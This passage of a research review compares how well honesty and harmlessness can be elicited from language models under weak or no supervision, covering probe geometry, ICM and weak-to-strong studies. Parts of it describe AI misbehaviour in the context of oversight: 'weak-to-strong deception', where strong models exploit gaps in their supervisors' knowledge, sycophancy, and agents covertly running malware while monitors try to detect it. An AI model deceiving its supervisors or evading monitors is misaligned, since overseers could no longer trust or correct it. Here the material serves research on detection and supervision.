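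Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found the same pattern in real activations. They computed difference-in-means directions for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, in three models. Swapping the labels in some of the pairs made the directions much shorter but barely turned them. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour turned the directions towards that behaviour. Steering still mostly worked when 10–20% of the data was corrupted. Beyond that, swapped labels weakened it considerably, although Anderson and colleagues note that adjusting the steering strength would undo most of this damage.

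The size of the turn depends on how strong the misleading feature is relative to the concept, not on how many directions the concept has. Unity can help indirectly if the supervisor makes different mistakes in different domains. For example, if nine topics share a truth direction but each has its own misleading feature three times as strong as truth, pooling them reduces the turn from 37 degrees to 14, because the features point in different directions and partly cancel. Pooling doesn't help if the same feature, such as technical wording, misleads the supervisor on all nine topics.

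Systematic errors can occur even when a concept is perfectly unified. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a task with a majority and a minority group, such as animals photographed in typical and unusual surroundings. The same rule determines the right answer in both groups. A student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the minority group is equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student may not do better even with unlimited weak labels.

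### Labels from a single domain

The geometry matters more when a supervisor has labels for fraud but none for poisons. In the simple model where each domain's direction has a shared part and a domain-specific part, let the cosine between any two domains' directions be 0.9 for truth and 0.5 for harm. These values are illustrative, and 0.5 is pessimistic, since the refusal directions for four kinds of harm had cosines of 0.73 to 0.92.

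If activations vary by one standard deviation in every direction and the class averages are $D$ apart, a probe from one domain separates the classes in another by $D$ times the cosine $c$. The formula from Ying and colleagues then gives an AUROC of $\Phi(cD/\sqrt{2})$.

| Distance between classes | Probe trained on the same domain | Transfer at cosine 0.9 (truth) | Transfer at cosine 0.5 (harm) |
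|---|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

When the signal is strong, labels for fraud are almost enough to detect poisons, even though the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Having separate directions for different harms makes detection harder mainly when the signal is weak. This is a problem for the simple version of the argument, which assumes that many directions always require many labels.

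Either concept can have poorly separated classes. The self-harm probes with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, and the truth probe that scored 0.82 on counting five cities, correspond to distances between classes of only 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. Ying and colleagues estimate much larger distances, above 20 in every dataset they tested. At such distances, even a cosine of 0.2 would give nearly perfect transfer. But they had fewer examples than dimensions for their largest model, which tends to make classes look further apart than they would on new data.

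Labelling more domains would improve harm probes more than truth probes. With classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, training on ten kinds of harm instead of one raises the AUROC on an eleventh from 0.70 to 0.76, while the same change for truth raises it from 0.83 to 0.84. Adding more kinds of harm would not raise the AUROC above 0.77, because the probe can't learn the part of the direction specific to the new kind from other kinds. Pooling also cancels unrelated errors almost as well for harm as for truth. In the example with nine misleading features, the pooled direction would be off by about 19 degrees at a cosine of 0.5, compared with 14 degrees for a perfectly shared direction.

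These calculations assume an equally strong signal in every domain and equal noise in all directions. Real noise is very uneven, and Ying and colleagues found near-perfect transfer between some truth probes with cosines close to zero.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

The calculations so far assume that the student just averages its labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when it can do better. In their example, a supervisor labels film reviews positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, mistakes included, and learn nothing about the other reviews. A linear probe on a language model's representations can copy the rule less easily, because reviews with similar meanings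 have similar representations.

Their theory requires the student to be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbouring texts, such as paraphrases, the same label. The data must also have "expansion", which means that any sufficiently large share $s$ of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours that make up more than $c \times s$ of the mislabelled ones. (This $c$ isn't a cosine.) A robust student that gets the correctly labelled examples right will then get many of their mislabelled neighbours right too.

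For a perfectly robust student, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the weak labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time and the student disagrees with 10% of its labels, the student's error is at most 8% when $c$ is 0.8. When $c$ is 0.4, the limit is 14%, so the theory no longer promises an improvement. The break-even point is $c = 2/3$.

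The results for film reviews fit this. Among negative reviews, where the estimate of $c$ was 0.85, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. Among positive reviews, where the estimate was about 0.50, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The student's error rates are the worst from five training runs. The estimates of $c$ come from a random search that could have missed less favourable groups of reviews.

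A second theorem covers examples the supervisor didn't label. It requires these examples to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled examples. With the same error rate and disagreement of 10%, and ignoring very small groups of examples, the student's error on these examples is at most about 3% when $c$ is 0.8. The limit rises to 50%, which is no better than guessing, when $c$ is 0.2.

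Applying this to harm requires deciding what counts as a neighbour. Paraphrasing can't link the topics, since no paraphrase turns a request about poisons into one about fraud. But the theory allows any definition, so neighbours could be requests with similar scores along a shared harm direction. If the shared part is strong, harmful requests about poisons will have mostly harmful neighbours in the fraud data. If it is weak, harmful and harmless requests will be neighbours, and a student that gives them all the same label will make mistakes. The result therefore depends again on the strength of the shared part, and the number of directions doesn't appear in the theory.

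A student can also avoid its supervisor's errors because it cannot represent them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student inherits only the part of the supervisor's errors that its features can express. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

The low dimension of the truth subspace therefore helps only someone who already knows where the subspace is, and Bürger and colleagues needed clean labels to find it. A probe restricted to the subspace's two directions could filter out most of the errors about technical-sounding statements. But an ordinary probe can use every entry of the activation, including those that represent technical wording, so it learns the errors even if truth itself has only one direction.

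### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning changes the activations, while training a probe does not, so the cosines measured beforehand may change too. Training on fraud could strengthen a general harm feature and improve transfer to poisons, but it could equally strengthen whatever feature explains the supervisor's mistakes. A flexible model with unlimited weak labels could learn every systematic error in them, however unified the concept is.

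The studies of intrinsic dimension and of minority groups both simplify fine-tuning by assuming that the model's weights barely change. The model then behaves like a linear classifier whose features are gradients, which measure how its output changes with each weight, rather than activations. Two kinds of harm could have similar activations but dissimilar gradients, or the reverse. Li and Cai note that their analysis does not apply if fine-tuning is nonlinear.

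The predictions are therefore better supported for probes than for fine-tuned models. This weakens the argument about honesty in particular, because honesty concerns how a model behaves.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

If honesty turned out to be easier to elicit, there would be at least two other explanations. Truth might be more salient than harmfulness, relative to the other features the labels could match. Salience matters when there are no labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that worked on other tasks did no better than chance when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found that most methods follow the most salient feature even if the prompt specifies another. The labels for truth might also be better, because people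 agree more about capital cities than about harm and their mistakes are closer to random.

| Experiment | If geometry explains it | If salience explains it | If label quality explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels from one domain, with truth and harm equally easy to detect there | Harm transfers worse | No difference | No difference |
| Plentiful labels from every domain, with the same rate of random errors | Almost no difference | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
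| Labels that fit both the concept and a second feature, with the second feature made gradually stronger | Truth and harm fail at about the same point within a domain | Harm fails first | Truth and harm fail at about the same point |
| The same number of clean labels, spread over more domains | Harm improves more | Little change, if the competing features stay the same | Little change |
| Truth labels with the same kinds of mistakes as harm labels | Harm still transfers worse | Harm is still harder if a competing feature is strong | Truth becomes as hard as harm |

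The clearest test of the geometric explanation would be to train a probe on clean labels from one domain and test it on another. Transfer can be poor because the signal is weak or because its direction differs between domains, so the test has to separate the two. In the shared-part model, dividing $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ for the transferred probe by $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ for the new domain's own probe gives the cosine between the two domains' directions, however strong the signal is. For example, if the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.70 and the new domain's own probe has 0.86, the cosine is about 0.5. If this ratio were no lower for harm than for truth, the geometric explanation would be wrong, even if harm probes had lower scores overall.

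## What weak-label experiments show for truth and for harm

If geometry made honesty easier to elicit, poor supervision should degrade results for truth less than results for harm. Researchers have almost always tested the two separately, with different models and datasets. Their results don't show a clear gap between truth and harm, and most of the failures seem to have causes other than geometry.

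### Eliciting truth and preferences without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues took weak supervision to its limit in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by using no outside labels at all. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's own predictions. For examples $x_i$ with provisional labels $y_i$, collected in a dataset $D$, it tries to maximize

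$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. After a hundred examples, a model can usually predict the next label if the labels mark which statements are true, but not if they are arbitrary. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels very predictable, so $I(D)$ subtracts a penalty for each contradiction, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem as correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

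Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random (eight often worked well) and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples that already have labels.
3. Give it the label the model considers most probable, given the current set.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
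5. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.
6. Repeat, sometimes revisiting earlier examples, and finally fine-tune the model on the labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base Llama 3.1 models. The tasks were to classify answers to TruthfulQA questions and solutions to GSM8K maths problems as correct or incorrect, and to decide which of two replies to an Alpaca instruction was "more helpful and harmless".

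| Source of training labels | TruthfulQA (70B) | GSM8K (8B) | Alpaca (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| One human annotator per example | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| CCS probe, for comparison | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

Truth seems far easier for ICM than helpfulness and harmlessness (90.9% against 68.0%), but the gap is at least as large with human supervision. ICM scored about one point lower than human supervision on truth and 2.5 points higher on the Alpaca preferences. The correct answer for an Alpaca pair is also just the majority vote of four people, so even a perfect judge of harm might score well below 100%.

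Alpaca is a poor test of harmlessness. Each pair of responses has a single label for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, and many of the instructions raise no question of harm, such as "Design a medium-level sudoku puzzle", so most of the labels presumably depend on helpfulness.

ICM's success on TruthfulQA isn't evidence that truth has a single direction either, because ICM doesn't search for a direction. It only needs the model to infer the intended concept from examples. CCS, which does search for a single direction, did much worse than ICM on all three tasks.

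One result suggests that truth may be the more salient concept. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, the labels for TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but the search on Alpaca almost always ended up giving every pair the same label. However, before any training, the base model was about 60% accurate on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so it started with an advantage on truth. The tasks also differed in form, since Alpaca asks for comparisons and TruthfulQA asks about single answers.

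Wen and colleagues also randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels always worked substantially better than these as examples in a prompt, which suggests that random errors aren't always the least damaging kind. ICM's errors are presumably ones the model would have made anyway, so copying them does little damage, while random errors contradict things the model would otherwise get right.

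Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful the labels are, which makes it harder to compare truth and harm fairly. Even if 10% of the labels were wrong for both, the errors might interfere less with the student's training in one case. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell. In their example, two situations look identical without clean labels, but a student trained on one supervisor's labels does better than the supervisor in the first and worse in the second.

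### An assistant trained without human labels

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses by whether one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. To cope with long examples, they split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part and used it to relabel the part left out. They then trained a reward model on the final labels to score responses, and used its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

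They compared this assistant with one trained the same way using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants' responses to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

The safety score is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmlessness needs labels for every kind of harm, though it may partly reflect that recent base models were trained on a lot of text about how assistants decline dangerous requests. The experiment can't show whether honesty would have been easier to elicit, because one label covered all three traits and RewardBench gave no separate score for honesty.

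The Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% at judging responses. But a model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the ICM-trained model, especially on difficult chat and maths questions.

### Moral judgments without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to ethics using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time in every model.

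They also used ETHICS, a benchmark organized by moral framework. The table compares each base model's accuracy before and after ICM, where they report it.

| Kind of judgment | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% | – |
| Justice and duty | about 58% → 80% | – | under 80% → 94% |
| Utilitarian | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% | 76% → 82% |

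In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM therefore did about as well on justice and duty as on TruthfulQA. The two studies used different data, so a difference of a few points means little, but ICM doesn't seem to work unusually well on truth.

The utilitarian results may be weak because some of the choices are very close, rather than because morality is divided. In that part of the benchmark, the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences. In one example, playing hide and seek either makes a little brother giggle or tires him out enough to take a nap. The scores also come from applying ICM to each framework separately, so they don't show whether labels for justice would have helped with duty.

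Moral judgment is only a stand-in for harmfulness. Judging whether it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat is different from judging whether to answer a request. Also, every item was a claim to be judged true or false, so the models might have used a general sense of truth to answer the moral questions.

### Features that compete with truth

ICM's failure on poems about the sun involved a preference that no model could have guessed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues studied more realistic cases, in which features compete.

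They tested base Llama 3.1 models with several methods that use either no labels or labels only for a much easier task. These included CCS, a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, and a method similar to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They did not test fine-tuning or supervision by a weaker model.

In the first experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. When Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most scores changed by less than five points when the researchers added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than two when they changed its tense.

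Canavan and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop in accuracy reflects sycophancy being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they don't measure salience separately, so their only evidence for this explanation is the drop itself. A professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is also normally a good reason to believe an answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model reasonably relying on evidence that happens to be worthless in this case.

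The next experiment used statements by politicians and other public figures, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods' answers still followed political leaning, except for methods that combined many directions found by principal component analysis.

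A similar test used comments from news sites and a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit. All but one of the methods matched the toxicity labels at least as well as they matched the labels for sexual explicitness.

So toxicity, the feature closest to harm, prevailed over its competing feature, but truth did not. If honesty were easier to elicit because truth is more salient than harm, one might have expected the opposite. But truth and toxicity were tested separately. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician's claim is correct, while a toxic comment is often recognizable from its wording. A direct comparison would need a dataset of comments that make factual claims, with accuracy and rudeness varied independently.

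Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. To test this, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean that the scores for both kinds of statement had the same distribution. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. Such methods might also give confident verdicts on borderline requests, where people disagree about harm and the model has no settled view.

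### From number comparisons to malicious commands

The same study contains the best available evidence that labels for truth can be used to detect harm. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while supposedly doing another task. The prompt included a description of the task, the list of commands and a question about whether they looked suspicious.

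One method was the probe trained on number comparisons. To score a sequence of commands, Canavan and colleagues compared the activations after adding "Yes" to the question with those after adding "No", so the probe estimated whether "Yes" was the true answer. Without any harm labels, it separated malicious from safe sequences with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

This is close to the proposed test of phrasing harm as a true-or-false question, but without the opposite question, whether the commands looked safe.

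The prompt also supplied much of the definition of harm. It included instructions to look for commands that were obfuscated, encoded or irrelevant to the task, so the probe only had to detect whether the model represented the input as matching that description. If changing the policy in the prompt were enough to cover other kinds of harm, it would matter less whether fraud and poisons have different directions.

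However, the method depends heavily on the model. The same probe scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. That model's activations did contain information about whether commands were malicious, since CCS reached 0.75 when trained on unlabelled sequences with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. The probe's lower score fits the earlier finding that truth directions for simple statements transfer poorly to judgments that take several steps. A stronger model may complete more of those steps before the probe reads its activations.

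Even 0.87 would be too low for many uses. If the scores for safe and malicious sequences were normally distributed with the same spread, the probe would catch only about 23% of malicious sequences at a 1% false-alarm rate. Running malware is also one of the clearer cases of harm, and nobody has shown that number comparisons would work as well for harassment or dangerous medical advice.

A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, which also complicates the comparison between methods. A method trained on the sequences could have learned to recognize the weaker model's style. The number probe could not have, so its score is more convincing.

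### Weak supervisors for toxicity and harmlessness

The first weak-to-strong experiments on harm date from 2024 and used models that were already old. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, and a student trained on correct labels scored 0.863. The weakly supervised student scored 0.750, recovering 18% of that gap.

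They then improved the labels by training several supervisors and combining their votes. The student's score rose to 0.754, but the supervisors' score also rose, and the share of the gap recovered fell slightly to 17%. The unsafe prompts came from existing datasets and many of the safe ones came from ChatGPT, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognize a prompt's source.

For toxicity, they trained models to continue a text and measured how toxic the continuations were, with lower scores being better. The average was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 with correct training data. Ye and colleagues report that the student recovered 37% of the gap. By their own formula, the figure should be

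$$\frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} \approx 0.63,$$

and 37% is the share that remained. Weak supervision therefore did much better on toxicity than on safety. That doesn't say much about either concept, because one task measures what a model writes and the other how well it classifies prompts.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied harmlessness in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, using pairs of responses in which people had preferred one as less harmful. Small GPT-2 models were trained on 4,000 correct labels, then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train larger GPT-2 and OPT models. The larger models usually chose the less harmful response more accurately than the small models that supervised them.

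Yang and colleagues then added a competing goal, either by rewarding the student for harmful choices or by also training it to be helpful. The student then misjudged some pairs it had previously judged correctly. Between about a fifth and more than half of these new mistakes were on pairs that a strong model trained on correct labels could judge confidently but the weak supervisor could not. The share grew as the gap between the weak and strong models widened. Yang and colleagues call this pattern weak-to-strong deception, and suspect that strong models exploit gaps in their supervisors' knowledge.

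A simpler explanation doesn't require the student to have knowledge its supervisor lacks. The student learned from the supervisor's probabilities, which were close to 50% on pairs where the supervisor was uncertain. A student that copied them would also be close to 50% on those pairs, so even a slight influence from another goal could change its choice. Results were similar when the student was trained only on the supervisor's choices, without probabilities, and when it was trained only on the supervisor's confident, correct labels. In both cases, the supervisor still gave the least useful guidance on pairs where it was uncertain.

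Harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness on many of the requests where harmlessness matters. Honesty can also conflict with other goals, such as pleasing the user, but the standard truth datasets mostly leave out such conflicts.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same harmlessness dataset. The most useful recent study is *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, in which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to helpfulness and harmlessness. They used three datasets for each trait and two model families, with supervisors of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion. They trained each student on weak labels from one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other two for the same trait.

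The table shows how far students were ahead of their supervisors after ordinary weak-to-strong training, averaged over the datasets.

| Trait and model family | Same dataset | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |
| Harmlessness, Llama | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen | +0.6 | +1.5 |

In both families, students improved more on harmlessness when the dataset was familiar, and more on helpfulness when it was new. We would expect this pattern if judgments of harm transfer less well. But the table compares students with their supervisors, which were also tested on the new datasets. If the harmlessness supervisors transferred well, their students had less room to improve on them. The datasets also differ in prompts, response styles and annotation policies, as well as in the harms they cover.

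On new datasets, students trained on weak labels were on average 6.4 points below their ceiling. Training on correct labels from their original dataset would still have left them about 5.2 points below it, so weak labels caused only about 1.2 points of the loss and the change of dataset caused the rest. These averages combine helpfulness and harmlessness, but they support the prediction that missing domains matter more than moderately inaccurate labels.

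Le and colleagues also tried penalizing students for moving their activations away from the original model's. In the Llama family, this raised the average improvement on new datasets from 3.7 to 5.7 points for helpfulness and from 1.9 to 2.6 for harmlessness. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have damaged representations that would have transferred to new datasets.

### Fairness and privacy

Some parts of safe behaviour are not concepts that labels can identify. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested fairness and privacy by using Pythia models with 14 million parameters to supervise ones with 410 million. For fairness, the models predicted people's incomes, and the researchers measured how much the predictions differed between men and women. After ordinary training, the larger models were no fairer than their supervisors. They became fairer only when training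 penalised unequal predictions in both models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured privacy by how much private email text they could extract from each model. They extracted 14% from the supervisor and 26% from the student with privacy protection in both stages of training, and 18% and 45% without it. Students never became more private than their supervisors, probably because larger models memorize more.

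A clear internal direction for "private information" would not have prevented this memorization. Harmlessness includes not revealing private information, so some parts of harmlessness may be hard to elicit for reasons unrelated to how a model represents harm.

### Geometry, salience, label quality and class balance

None of these experiments compares honesty with harmlessness under the same weak labels. Wen and colleagues combine the two in one label, Le and colleagues compare harmlessness with helpfulness, and most of the others study a single trait. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for how well it helps predict other models' answers, so its results aren't comparable with those on harmlessness. The truth experiments mostly test whether a model can recognize a correct statement, not whether it will make one under pressure.

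The geometric explanation has the least direct support, since nobody has varied the number of directions while keeping the labels the same. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests of hundreds of Pythia and OLMo training checkpoints. Students outperformed their supervisors only after enough pre-training, and their advantage grew as concepts became more clearly represented along linear directions. But models improve in many ways during training, so general progress could explain both changes. A concept can also be clearly linear within each domain and still have a different direction in each one.

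Yao and colleagues' theory has more to do with salience. It assumes that one direction dominates the training data, and that pre-training moves the model towards it. Weak labels can then finish the job if this direction is close enough to the right one. Let $w$ be the student's direction, $v_*$ the right one, and $\nabla L$ the gradient that training follows downhill. Near $v_*$, they prove that

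$$\langle \nabla L(w),\ w - v_* \rangle \ \ge\ \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

$\phi$ is an upper bound on the bias from the supervisor's mistakes, and $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards $v_*$. The right-hand side is positive only when the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from $v_*$, so training is guaranteed to bring the student closer only until it reaches that distance. After that, the supervisor's bias may outweigh the pull from correct labels. In this account, salience determines whether the student starts in the right region, and label quality determines how close it gets to $v_*$. The theory assumes only one direction, so the number of directions is not a factor in it.

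Salience also fits the failures best. It would explain why methods followed political leaning when the prompt asked about correctness, and why a professor's opinion disrupted them more than punctuation did. But it doesn't favour truth over harm, since methods picked up a competing feature instead of truth in one case, and toxicity instead of a competing feature in another.

Label quality is a plausible reason why harmlessness looks harder in practice. On Alpaca, the model's own labels worked better than one person's, and much safety training has relied on single annotators. Clearer labels or a written policy might remove much of the apparent difference between truth and harm.

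Researchers have studied class balance less. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so unlabelled data for harm will usually contain mostly harmless examples, while researchers tend to build truth datasets with equal numbers of true and false statements. When at least 99% of the command sequences used for training were safe, every method that Canavan and colleagues tested scored 0.75 or lower, except the larger model's number probe, which didn't use those sequences.

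Imbalance can affect truth as well. CCS did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but about as well as usual, or better, when trained only on incorrect ones. A developer who wants to catch falsehoods among mostly accurate answers could therefore have the same problem as one looking for rare attacks.
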